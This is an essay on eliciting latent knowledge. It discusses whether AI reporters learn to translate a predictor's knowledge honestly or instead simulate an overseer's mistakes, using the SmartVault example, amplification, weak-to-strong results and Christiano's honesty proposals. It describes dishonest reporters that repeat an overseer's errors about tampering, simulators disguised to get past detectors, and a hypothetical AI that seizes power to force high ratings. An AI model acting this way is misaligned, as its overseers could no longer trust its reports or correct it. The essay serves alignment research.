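In the SmartVault, the predictor may well have already computed what the owner believes. If one of the cameras covers the entrance, the predictor has to compute what she will conclude from the footage to predict whether she will come running in. Her belief about the diamond is then somewhere in the predictor's internal state, and a simulator can look it up just as the translator looks up the diamond's actual state. The translator loses its main advantage because both reporters can reuse the predictor's computation.

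Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar danger for researchers who inspect neural networks directly. Someone looking for the neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one that represents a human's belief about the diamond. They suggest that the neuron's connections to other neurons might reveal the difference. They would also like to train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that the predictor stays uncertain about what the human evaluators can do and can't have computed their verdicts in advance.

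But they don't treat shared parameters as the central problem. Even if the designers stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, the reporter could learn its own, which might still be simpler than translating.

Amplification provides another shortcut for predicting an overseer. In the five-round example, simulating the last overseer step by step means making ten calls to M(4) and modeling what the human does with the replies. But M(4) learned from the previous overseer, who probably agrees with the last one on most questions, so a single call to M(4) can predict most of the last overseer's answers. Training M(5) then produces a better copy that takes the same compute per call.

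A call to M(5) may still take too much compute. If M(5) is as large as the predictor, one call takes as much compute as running the predictor, and a translator that needs 0.1 percent of that uses a thousand times less. So the defense can survive even if a distilled copy exists. The defense is weaker if the assistants share most of their layers with the predictor, as Christiano has often imagined, because much of the computation for a call to M(5) is then done before the reporter starts. If the shared layers do 99.95 percent of it, the reporter only has to do the remaining 0.05 percent, which is half the compute that translation needs.

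M(4) is also out of date, so the designers can penalize a reporter that relies on it. Suppose the new overseer corrects M(4) on one training question in 100. Such a reporter then has an answer loss of 0.01, about nine times the translator's total of 0.0011 in the earlier example. Training questions on which the overseer overrules her own assistants are therefore especially useful, at least until someone trains M(5) on them.

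Christiano has given a reason to think that an amplified overseer is hard to simulate in general: a model can't easily simulate another model as large as itself, let alone several working together. It would need some trick, such as predicting how a game among equally capable players will end without playing it through. He didn't think such a trick would necessarily add much complexity, and he worried that predicting a simpler labeling process might require similar tricks.

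Improving the overseer doesn't guarantee that S will overtake T either. The Alignment Research Center considers a sequence of increasingly careful overseers, H(1), H(2), ..., whose judgments eventually become correct. Designers might train a reporter on the first N of them and hope that it generalizes to the truth. But the reporter could learn to imitate H(M), an overseer somewhat better than any in the training data. If H(M) is simpler and faster to simulate than the translator is to run, training doesn't favor truthful reporting over imitation, and H(M) may still miss some kinds of tampering.

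The designers could label each answer with the number of the overseer who gave it, so that a reporter that always answers as H(M) would fail to reproduce the mistakes of weaker overseers. The reporter would then have to learn how the answers depend on the number. According to the Center, the simplest way to do that is probably to model how the training data was produced. There is no reason to expect such a model to answer truthfully when it is asked to answer as an overseer far beyond any that could have produced the data.

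### What each hope assumes about amortization

| | Iterated amplification | Expensive-overseer defense |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an answer | Some model within the budget gives the overseer's correct answers | Every reporter that follows her into error costs more than T + εc/λ |
| Existing shortcuts | Each new model can build on what the last one learned | Neither the predictor nor the assistants offer her verdicts more cheaply than the translator can read the facts |
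| Labels | Researchers can afford enough of them to teach a model her answers | They are accurate enough to keep ε small |
| Training | It can find the cheap model | It charges for time, or sets a limit between T and S |

Nothing in the left column contradicts the right one. Amplification works just as well whether a full copy of the overseer takes twice as much computation as translation or a million times as much, as long as some model that gives her correct answers fits the compute budget. The defense has much less room for error, since one good shortcut can defeat it.

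Advances in amortization can also help the translator, though, because it can learn shortcuts too. If ten of the predictor's nodes are nearly always enough to tell where the diamond is, the translator can check those and ignore the other billions. As training methods improve, T and S may both fall, and the defense depends on which falls further.

### Would a few labels be enough?

Suppose that a cheap simulator does exist and S is below T. The defense could still work if training never finds it. Let n be the number of labels from the expensive overseer, with n(T) the number it takes to learn the translator and n(S) the number it takes to learn the cheap simulator. The designers need

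n(T) ≤ n < n(S)

This limit doesn't apply to amplification, because the researchers can collect many more labels when they train the assistants. The earlier argument about "giant ratios" of compute relied on a similar hope.

A small number of labels is also easier to get right. Christiano and colleagues point out that if 10,000 labels are enough, the designers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. Even at exactly that rate, the whole set has a 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes if errors are independent.

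But using few labels doesn't necessarily favor a truthful reporter. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information. Ten labels could in principle single out one of about 1,000 ready-made candidates, but a reporter that takes 10,000 bits to specify needs at least 10,000 labels. In Christiano's illustration, translation takes 10,000 bits and imitation takes 1,000, so any set of labels large enough to teach translation is more than large enough to teach imitation. Limiting labels works much like a complexity penalty and fails for the same reason when the translator takes many bits to specify.

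The few-labels argument is more convincing in combination with a speed penalty, because the explicit simulator may be easy to learn but slow, while the amortized one is fast but has many shortcuts to learn. With made-up numbers:

| Reporter | Bits to learn | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit simulator | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Amortized simulator | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

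With 50,000 labels, training can't learn the amortized simulator. It can easily learn the explicit simulator, but the speed penalty makes that simulator score worse than the translator. The defense therefore works here even though the amortized simulator exists and is faster, and amplification can still build the amortized simulator elsewhere with millions of labels.

It works because the translator is much shorter than the amortized simulator. That difference in length may not hold in the hardest cases of ELK, where Christiano and colleagues warn that the honest reporter may need a lot of data. If the translator is 10 million bits long, the designers need at least 10 million labels, which could be more than enough to teach the amortized simulator too.

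Amplification can also make the amortized simulator much easier to learn. Its million bits are a problem only for a reporter that has to learn them from labels. A reporter that starts from the parameters of M(5) already has those bits, and a few labels may be enough to recover the overseer's judgment. The designers could instead start from a predictor that has never trained on her verdicts, but its general knowledge of people might already include much of what the reporter needs to simulate her.

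They could also try to make the translator easier to learn, for example by having the reporter share parameters with the predictor, but Christiano and colleagues warn that the reporter may then pick up the predictor's model of people first. Keeping their parameters separate reduces that risk, but then the translator, too, has to learn more from labels.

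## Are an overseer's mistakes harder to predict than its correct answers?

A shortcut that reproduced only the overseer's correct verdicts would be harmless, because a reporter built on it would agree with her whenever she was right and disagree whenever she was wrong. The hopes that she is easy to distill and too hard to simulate are therefore both safe if a model can learn to predict her correct verdicts with little compute but not her mistaken ones. If her mistakes are just as easy to predict, every improvement in distillation may also speed up the dangerous reporter, which reproduces those mistakes.

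### Many routes to the truth

There is good reason to expect an overseer's mistakes to be harder to predict than her correct answers. When a diamond is stolen, the pedestal weighs less, the reflections on the wall disappear, and the motor log of a mechanical arm records that it lifted something. A model can use any of these traces, including ones the overseer never looks at, to predict her verdict when she is right, without knowing anything about her.

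An overseer's mistakes depend on which sensor she trusted, which report she read first, and which assistant gave her a bad answer. Two accountants who add up a long column correctly will get the same total by any method. If they both make mistakes, their totals will probably differ, and to predict either one you would have to know which digit that accountant misread.

This should be even more true of an amplified overseer. In the five-round example, her verdict depends on 100,000 calls to the first model. If she cross-checks the answers, most of the bad ones won't change her verdict. It goes wrong only when she misses a particular few of them together. To predict the mistake, a model might have to work out which ones she will miss.

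But a column of figures can have many wrong totals, while the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has only one wrong answer. To predict the overseer's mistakes on a yes-or-no question like this, one only has to predict when she will be wrong.

### Predicting that a search will fail

Even that can be easy if the overseer's job is to look for tampering. In the earlier example, a watcher thinks of three of the hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and finds no sign of them. It would be hard to forecast which three she thinks of, but if they are a random choice, the chance that they include the one weakness the operator used is only 3 percent, so the forecast "she will find nothing" is right 97 times in 100. Similarly, if customs officers open one container in fifty, a smuggler can expect his to get through without knowing which ones they will open.

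A longer search makes little difference. If she checks six weaknesses instead of three, she does twice the work, and the forecast is still right 94 times in 100. The most likely mistake for an overseer who searches is to find nothing wrong, and a model can predict that without searching.

Imagine 1,000 scenes, with made-up numbers. The diamond is safe in 900 of them. A thief takes it in the other 100, and the overseer catches 60 of these thefts and misses 40. The table shows how often three reporters would give the same answer as her:

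| Reporter | Safe scenes (900) | Thefts she catches (60) | Thefts she misses (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "safe" | 900 | 0 | 40 |
| Looks for a few obvious signs of theft | 900 | 50 | 40 |
| Direct translator | 900 | 60 | 0 |

The reporter that looks for obvious signs reproduces all her mistakes with no extra computation. It fails to match her verdicts in only ten cases, in which she judged correctly and had noticed something less obvious.

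So a reporter may not need any computation to reproduce the overseer's mistakes. It needs computation to flag the thefts she catches, because those appear in training, but it can output "safe" for everything else. The defense then depends on whether a reporter can flag those thefts without also detecting the ones she misses.

### Belief before truth

The overseer's mistake can even be predictable before the fact itself is. In the earlier example from Christiano and colleagues, the thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond only if nobody can ever find out, so a reporter can answer "safe" before the predictor has worked out whether he takes it.

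This reporter goes through the predictor's results in order and stops when continuing is no longer worth the computation. A rough argument is enough, such as one based on a faster, less accurate model of the scene. The reporter only has to show that people are very unlikely to be confident that the diamond is gone, not that they will think it is safe.

If the predictor is huge, looking for such an argument is worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. For example, if the next stretch of the predictor's reasoning takes a billion operations and the search takes a million, the search needs to succeed only slightly more than once in a thousand attempts.

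Her belief is predictable early because the thief is competent enough to make sure she will see nothing, whether or not he goes through with the theft. Such cases could also be more common in use than in training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault's own AI might tamper in this way because no other kind of tampering makes the bad reporter output "safe." A search for plans that look good would then favor the cases in which her mistake is easy to predict.

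### Which tampering would she catch?

The reporter in this example has to predict that nobody will find out, which presumably requires detecting the hacked camera and judging how well the thief hid what he did. More generally, a reporter that outputs "tampering" when the overseer would catch it, and "safe" when she wouldn't, may first have to detect the tampering and then work out whether she would. That takes all the computation of the direct translator and more, so a speed penalty would favor the translator. If training produced the simulator anyway, the simulator would at least contain a translator.

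Whether this reply works depends on how her catches differ from her misses. Suppose a bank clerk compares signatures only on checks above $1,000. You can predict her verdict on a small check from the amount alone, but you have to examine the signature to predict her verdict on a large one. If the bank also has an expert examine some of the small checks and trains a model on his verdicts, the amount is no longer enough to predict the model's verdict on a small check. In the vault, the operator who labels her own tampering plays the expert's role, but only for tampering that people can think of.

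The reply is weaker for attacks beyond human understanding. A person could have hit on such an attack only by accident, so a reporter that predicts an operator's labels might predict that she would be as surprised as anyone watching, and answer "safe." Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an accident is not the most likely explanation. A reporter that reasoned carefully might conclude that somebody had killed the operator and that a more intelligent AI was now running the vault. They still find "safe" a very plausible answer, because nothing so improbable would have appeared in training. A reporter that answered "safe" would reproduce the overseer's mistake without detecting the tampering.

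### Learnable mistakes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of predictable mistakes. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. Let Y be a fact, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and let E be an evaluator's best guess about Y. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, somewhere in training,

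most probable value of E, given what the agent sees ≠ most probable value of Y, given what the agent sees

Suppose the agent sees a program that has a bug with probability 80 percent. The evaluator is an engineer who finds 30 percent of such bugs and never reports one that isn't there. She will report a bug with probability 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent. The agent's best guess is that the program is faulty but that she will call it correct, so the agent can learn to predict her mistake. If she found 90 percent of the bugs, she would report one with probability 72 percent, and the two guesses would agree.

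The agent can learn to predict the overseer's mistakes without knowing exactly which bugs she overlooks. If she misses more than half of the bugs of some kind, its best guess is that she will miss the next one, even when it is certain the bug is there. But if she gives the wrong verdict on one program in ten for no discoverable reason, its best guess is still that she will give the correct verdict.

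Two theorems follow about "robustly capable" agents, which choose the policy with the highest expected reward. According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. The proof is that the agent earns reward by matching the evaluator, so when her likely verdict differs from the likely truth, the best policy is to give her verdict.

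Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The feedback can't distinguish these two agents, just as it can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is.

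Friedl and colleagues set aside limits on computation. They mention that an AI might draw better conclusions than a person because it has more compute, but they assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world. Under this assumption, if an evaluator's mistakes depended on the result of hashing the video file a million times in succession, they would count as learnable because the agent has the file, but no trained model could predict them in practice.

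The expensive-overseer defense relies on a penalty for computation. This penalty breaks the tie between policies that training would otherwise favor equally, so Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply. Theorem 5.1 doesn't carry over directly either, because the best policy now copies a learnable mistake only if the reward for matching it exceeds the penalty for the computation needed to predict it.

The theorems are strong evidence that better feedback alone can't guarantee honesty, but they don't show whether mistakes take more computation to predict than the truth. They also assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so they leave out the problem of mapping one set of variables to the other, which could make direct translation slow.

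### Repairing the labels

If learnable mistakes in the labels favor the simulator, the designers could try to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to do this.

One option is to penalize only clear errors. If a reporter has to predict a person's exact answers, any quirk of hers, such as a habit of rounding probabilities to the nearest ten percent, gives the simulator an advantage. The designers could show her the reporter's answer next to an alternative and assign a loss of 1 only if the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse, which an honest answer should almost never be. Probabilities are harder to judge this way. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10 percent chance of staying in the room and it stayed, it isn't clear that 90 percent would have been a better answer. Christiano and colleagues think that a more realistic predictor, from which the designers can draw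 many samples, avoids this problem.

Another approach is to train an AI critic to point out ways a label might be wrong. The person withdraws her judgment if she is no longer sure. She can withdraw many judgments as long as she is almost certain of enough of the rest, perhaps with one error in a billion. The critic's job should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict what will happen, what people will conclude, and what is true.

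So this remedy depends on her mistakes being predictable. If a model can predict a mistake with little computation, a critic may be able to flag it before it becomes a label. The remaining mistakes would tend to be hard to predict, and therefore also hard for a simulator to reproduce. But the critic has to report flaws to her that it has detected and she hasn't, which is close to the problem ELK is meant to solve.

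The designers could also recheck the most influential labels. They would first find scenes where the simulator and the honest reporter disagree, then estimate how much each training label affects the answers there. If a few labels out of a billion make training favor the simulator, these estimates should identify them. The designers could then discard those labels or redo them more carefully than they could label the whole dataset.

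None of this helps much if she would make the same mistake when she rechecks. If a camera is hacked well, she will be confident in the wrong answer both times, and the critic may not detect the hack either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, expects this problem with sufficiently powerful AI, because the best way to predict the labels will include a model of the person who assigns them. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about labeling errors than about the tie between two reporters with perfect scores, because any training method that breaks the tie can also tolerate a few wrong labels.

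### Do students copy their supervisors' errors?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with small language models in the role of supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much compute in pretraining as the smallest. To measure success, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct labels and calculated

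share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student with correct labels − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. A student that copied every error would score 0. In a side experiment on classifying images, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, its student 64.2 percent, and the student with correct labels 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42 percent of the gap. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

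The students often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. This suggests that the students learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. On language tasks, stopping training at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

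Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students, although they had more capacity to learn them. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's label, further reduced the copying of errors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

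These results give some support to the view that mistakes are harder to learn than the truth, but they depend on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the supervisors' accuracy the same and changed only how predictable their errors were. Each supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the features a language model had extracted from science questions. The student had access to all the features, so it could imitate the supervisor exactly.

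| Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own, which the student can reproduce exactly | The student is hardly more accurate than the supervisor |
| Random errors, at the same rate | The student is much more accurate than its labels |
| Random errors added to a 300-feature supervisor's labels | The student is about as accurate as that supervisor |

In the last case, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones. Burns and colleagues warn that their main experiments may understate this problem, because a large language model may be poor at predicting how small models fail, while a superhuman one will probably be very good at predicting how people fail.

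Later work suggests that AI assistants in the overseer's team may make her mistakes more predictable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the errors of different language models overlap. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance, so a useful measure has to subtract that. In its simplest form it is

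similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such models that agreed on 91 percent of questions would score 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

Without an answer key, nine models judged other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions. They gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. This held even after correcting for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71 percent of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a larger Llama model. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent.

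Goel and colleagues also ran weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models, and the student gained more on tasks where its errors differed more from its supervisor's. Across popular models, errors became more similar as capability increased. If the overseer's assistants resemble the predictor, a reporter built on the predictor could predict some of the overseer's mistakes by checking which wrong answers the predictor rates as correct.

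But the dangerous mistakes for ELK are those the overseer makes and the predictor doesn't, and similarity between models doesn't make those easier to predict. If the predictor is wrong about the same fact, the direct translator will also give the wrong answer, and there is no hidden knowledge to report.

### Predicting what a learner will get wrong

Teachers often know the right answer and want to predict what a student will say instead. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this with a 397-billion-parameter language model. The system describes a student from past work, predicts how the student will handle the next question, turns that prediction into constraints, and writes the student's answer within them.

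They compared it with simpler methods, such as asking the same model to play a student. In recorded tutoring sessions, those methods answered without errors on 82 to 93 percent of the turns where the real learner had made an error, because the model kept using its own knowledge.

HACHIMI-II did better, reproducing 31.5 percent of the real errors in one set of sessions and 56.5 percent in another, compared with 17.2 and 11.0 percent for the best simpler method. A predicted error matched a real one only if both involved the same type of knowledge, the same stage of the solution, and the same kind of confusion. In one session, a learner expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, and the system predicted that exact error. But the reported scores imply that only about 37 percent of its predicted errors in the first set, and 25 percent in the second, matched a real one.

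The researchers also tested the system on exam-style questions, where it predicted whether each learner would get each question right. The natural comparison is with a rule that makes the same prediction every time:

| Questions | Answered correctly by real learners | Best constant prediction is right | HACHIMI-II is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade mathematics, in Chinese | 83% | 83% | 75% |
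| Multiple-choice mathematics | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| Science section of a Brazilian national exam | 39% | 61% | 63% |

The system reproduced each group's overall accuracy well, but it was little better than a constant baseline at predicting which questions a learner would miss, and worse on the first set. This supports the view that particular mistakes are hard to predict. However, learners also guess and lose concentration, which no record of their past work captures, so a careful overseer's mistakes may be easier to predict.

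An example from Jiang and colleagues suggests that a model can predict some mistakes without knowing the correct answer, although they argue that it must know the correct solution to judge where a learner will depart from it. If their claim held for overseers, simulating an overseer's mistakes would take at least as much computation as finding the truth. In the example, a student walks 300 meters at 10 meters per minute and returns at 15, and the question asks for the average speed. The correct answer is 12, because the trips take 30 and 20 minutes and cover 600 meters. The system predicted that the learner would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. Averaging 10 and 15 takes less work than finding the correct answer and doesn't require knowing it.

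Mistakes that come from skipping a step, such as when an overseer accepts the footage because she didn't check the camera's memory, may often be like this.

### Can a small model stand in for the overseer?

A small model trained on an overseer's verdicts could agree with the overseer on most questions and still predict its mistakes poorly. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed from their system the stage that predicts how a learner will handle the next question. In the larger set of tutoring sessions, with 17,256 student turns, the reduced system matched whether a turn was correct, incorrect, or neither better than the full system did, but it reproduced only 9.9 percent of the real errors. Most turns contained no error, so missing the errors barely affected its score.

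A stand-in like that could be very useful for amplification, because it would give the overseer's correct answers and leave out many of her mistakes. It might still fail on hard questions. Burns and colleagues trained models on up to 50,000 easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. On hard puzzles, the models did about as well as before this training, or slightly worse.

Small models are less suitable as overseers in experiments on the defense that relies on the overseer being too computationally demanding to simulate. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor is smaller than the student, so the student could in principle run the supervisor's whole computation and have capacity left over. An amplified overseer, by contrast, uses far more computation than the model that learns from it.

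The experiment with science questions comes closest to testing the defense, because it varies how predictable the errors are while keeping accuracy the same. But it didn't include the errors the defense relies on, which a model could work out only with more computation than it would need to report the truth. The experiment's predictable errors took almost no computation to reproduce, and its unpredictable ones were random.

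## How could one training scheme use both ideas, and how could it be tested?

The ELK report contains a plan in which amplification and ELK each do part of the work. Christiano and colleagues explain it with an imaginary AI called Cakey, which trains by baking cakes and getting a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious they are. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and makes people rate every cake a 10 for the rest of time. The designers would like to have the knowledge Cakey gained without training anything to maximize cake scores. Their plan has four steps:

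1. Search for instructions that would let an amplified human bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's, using imitative generalization.
2. Solve ELK for any part of the instructions that nobody can read. If they include an opaque simulation of the world, for example, find out what in it corresponds to people being alive.
3. Have the amplified human score possible futures with the help of the simulation and the translation.
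4. Distill her scores into a reward model, which stands in for her when the designers train a new AI.

In step 3, she only has to answer everyday questions, not judge the far future. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight. She asks what would happen to her by tomorrow under each plan, and learns that one of her two future selves would miss a meal. She would rather leave further decisions to the one who ate. That version then chooses among versions of herself a day later, and so on, until a much wiser person judges the plan. The AI only has to predict these choices roughly.

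| Step | Where it needs cheap distillation | Where it needs costly simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for instructions | Models must imitate her judgments of a huge number of candidates | Nowhere |
| Translate the opaque parts | Assistants help her label scenes | Imitating her must cost more than translating, if a speed penalty is to favor the translator |
| Score futures | Assistants help her compare them | Nowhere |
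| Build the reward model | One model must give her scores quickly | Nowhere |

The plan would work with any solution to ELK, so it doesn't depend on the expensive-overseer defense. Christiano and colleagues think that much of the difficulty is in step 2. Even if all four steps succeed, the new AI might behave well in training and seize power afterward.

### Huskies on grass

Imitative generalization replaces a neural network's way of extrapolating with a person's. In Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), the example task is to identify dog breeds in photos. All the huskies in the labeled photos stand on snow, but some in the unlabeled photos stand on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a picture with white pixels in the bottom half, which fits the labeled photos perfectly. A person would find it far more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog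 that looks like a wolf.

The method searches for the written instructions z with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before she sees any photos. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability she would give to the correct label yᵢ for photo xᵢ if she followed them. If she finds the wolf rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, the wolf rule starts with a lead of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If she would give the correct label for some photo a 99 percent chance under the snow rule and only 1 percent under the wolf rule, the snow rule gains 4.6, so two such photos would outweigh her initial judgment.

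Nobody could judge every candidate on every photo, so the designers train models to imitate her judgments and keep retraining them as the search continues. They then give the best instructions to people, who use them to label a sample of the new photos, including huskies on grass. A final model learns from those labels, so it doesn't have to extrapolate a rule from snow to grass.

The instructions could be too long for anyone to read, which is why the plan adds amplification. They could also be impossible to write down. To help a blind person recognize huskies from text alone, you would have to explain how to find edges in a grid of pixels. Barnes therefore considers letting z be a neural network with notes attached, such as "this neuron detects dog ears." A snow detector with the note "husky" would fit the labeled photos just as well, but people could reject that note if they saw that ears,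 tail and fur had no effect on the neuron. It still isn't clear that notes could make everything a network has learned usable.

If people can't find any diamonds in the best model, as in the earlier counterexample, they could still watch the model run and might recognize the right translation much faster than they could have discovered the model themselves. But to train a reporter, they would have to spell out how they recognized the translation, which is the problem step 2 has to solve.

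The order of the steps also matters because, before step 2 begins, step 1 produces models that can imitate the amplified human's judgments with little compute. The designers shouldn't start the reporter from those models' parameters. If they later build a stronger predictor and need a new reporter, they should also keep that reporter away from the reward model from step 4, which imitates the same judgments.

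### An honest answer that pays for itself

In 2021, Christiano proposed a different design, in which amplification makes the labels harder to imitate. The model has two outputs, or heads. One reports the information in its world model, and the other predicts what a person would say. In his illustration from earlier, the world model takes a trillion bits (N), the reporting head adds 10,000, and the predicting head adds only 1,000, so a preference for short descriptions favors imitation.

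But the world model also has to describe people, and people mostly use words correctly. If you already know what the words mean, you need fewer bits to describe the speakers. Christiano's proposal takes advantage of this by filling in the model in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest, but allows only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. If one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of people passes that test, the test saves 10,000 bits:

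(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is exactly what imitation alone would take, so the honest head saves as much as it adds, but that only produces a tie. To break the tie, Christiano uses two ways of labeling. In the simple process, a person answers questions about what is happening around her. The complex process can draw on extra cameras, several people and AI assistants. He thinks amplification is probably the most important difference, because a model can't easily predict a team of copies of itself.

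The two heads have to agree only on questions that the simple process gets right. The head that gives the answers also trains on some questions where the complex process caught a mistake. If imitating the complex process takes 2,000 bits, the main candidates are:

| Head that gives the answers | Other head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the simple process | Any | Doesn't fit the data |
| Honest | Imitates the simple process | N + 1,000 |
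| Honest | Imitates the complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates the complex process | Imitates the complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates the complex process | Imitates the simple process | More than N + 1,000, if the two processes usually agree |

The honest head wins by at most 1,000 bits out of a trillion, under assumptions Christiano calls "somewhat-heroic." Distillation could easily eliminate that advantage. If the model started from the parameters of a distilled copy of the complex process, imitating that process might take only 500 additional bits, and imitation would win at N + 500.

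### Rocks for brains

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, identifies several ways a dishonest model could undercut the honest one.

The most serious problem for the original version is that a dishonest model can use the second stage to require that one part of each training example predict the rest, instead of requiring the heads to agree. That condition might determine most of the world model, including how people talk. If the honest model uses the same condition, also requiring agreement would save few additional bits. Even a partial overlap in the savings would matter. In Christiano's example, if agreement saved 8,500 bits instead of 10,000, the honest model would take N + 2,500 bits and imitation only N + 2,000, so imitation would be favored.

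Hubinger's repair requires the heads to agree on every possible input, not just the training examples. People would give wrong answers to many of those questions, so the model also needs a test for whether a person understands the question. But a description of people who understand nothing passes automatically, because no questions are left on which the heads have to agree. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem. Such descriptions are short, so the agreement test no longer saves many bits. He considers this basically fatal to the repaired version, unless someone can pick out a set of basic questions without referring to the model of people.

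A model could also save bits by describing people who never let certain things happen. For example, if nobody it describes ever chooses to live for a million years, it doesn't need to describe what people that old would say. Another difficulty is that the model may need extra bits to specify which of its parts belong to which stage.

All these objections concern the length of descriptions, so they leave open whether a penalty on computation would work. But they show that a training rule can have many loopholes even when its arithmetic looks right.

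### Taking the translator out

If the winning reporter contains a direct translator alongside other tricks, Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to extract it. An amplified human would have the same task as the reporter, which is to answer the training questions correctly while keeping the penalty low, and imitative generalization would search for information that helps her do this.

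Suppose the search finds two useful rules for the SmartVault. One is that the diamond is on the pedestal if nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor have the same value. The other is that if the lights never went out, she can answer "yes" without further checks. Both improve her score, the second because it saves time and is always right in training. When the designers want the truth, they ask her to use the first rule and ignore the second.

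This design relies on both hopes. The rule about nodes 38 and 187 will turn up only if simulating the overseer is slow on some training questions. An amplified human is too slow to play millions of rounds, so a model has to learn to imitate her play. The search must also find tricks at least as well as ordinary training does, and writing the tricks in a form people can use may take more computation. Christiano and colleagues think people's sense of what is plausible could help the search.

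### Using the copy as a detector

A distilled copy of the overseer could also help detect a simulator. The Alignment Research Center describes proposals to reject any reporter that is useful for predicting what people will believe. One version trains another model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's internal activity. Another looks for similarities between the reporter and a model already known to predict people, and amplification would supply such a model.

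The Center replies that a simulator can be disguised. Cryptographers think it may be possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that others can run it but can't adapt it to any other task. Less elaborate scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a scrambled simulator will also be simpler and faster than a translator.

That reply is weaker if the overseer really is expensive to simulate. Let O be the extra computation needed for the disguise. With T for the translator's computation and S for the simulator's, as before, the disguised simulator is faster only if

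S + O < T

If S is close to T, even a modest O would make the translator need less compute. Nobody has shown how large O would have to be.

Another proposal gives the predictor a helper that is good at reasoning in human terms. The reporter translates the predictor's unfinished work for the helper, and the predictor uses the helper's conclusions. A human simulator gains nothing from the helper, because it has already done the human reasoning itself. But a reporter could invent a scene, unrelated to the vault, in which a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The helper would then work out the result.

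Christiano and colleagues would combine many imperfect methods if they had to act with little preparation. They would push amplification as far as possible to improve the labels, train many reporters under different penalties, and reject a plan if any reporter found tampering, so one honest reporter would be enough to catch it. But using more reporters would also produce more false alarms. If ten reporters each independently raised false alarms on 1 percent of safe plans, together they would block nearly 10 percent of those plans.

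### Asking a model about French

Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes a way to study honest reporting with existing models. Researchers would take a language model pretrained on a lot of English and French text and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. Human raters would check its answers about grammar and the meanings of words, but not about tone. Bilingual speakers would then test whether it also answers questions about tone accurately, since it must have learned something about tone to predict French text.

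Christiano expected this to fail unless the model was also trained to give plausible answers. People who can't judge tone can still recognize the wrong kind of answer. If they ask whether a writer is angry or sad and the model gives a dictionary definition, they can penalize it. This training would leave models that either answer truthfully or merely sound plausible, and answering truthfully might be easier to learn. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* objected that such training would make the answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, and so might hide the problem.

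Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result in the translation experiment at about 50 percent. His biggest concern was that the model's training text would contain many honest explanations of French and few convincing false ones. A model that explains its moves in Go or the video game StarCraft would be a better test if it had never read about the game.

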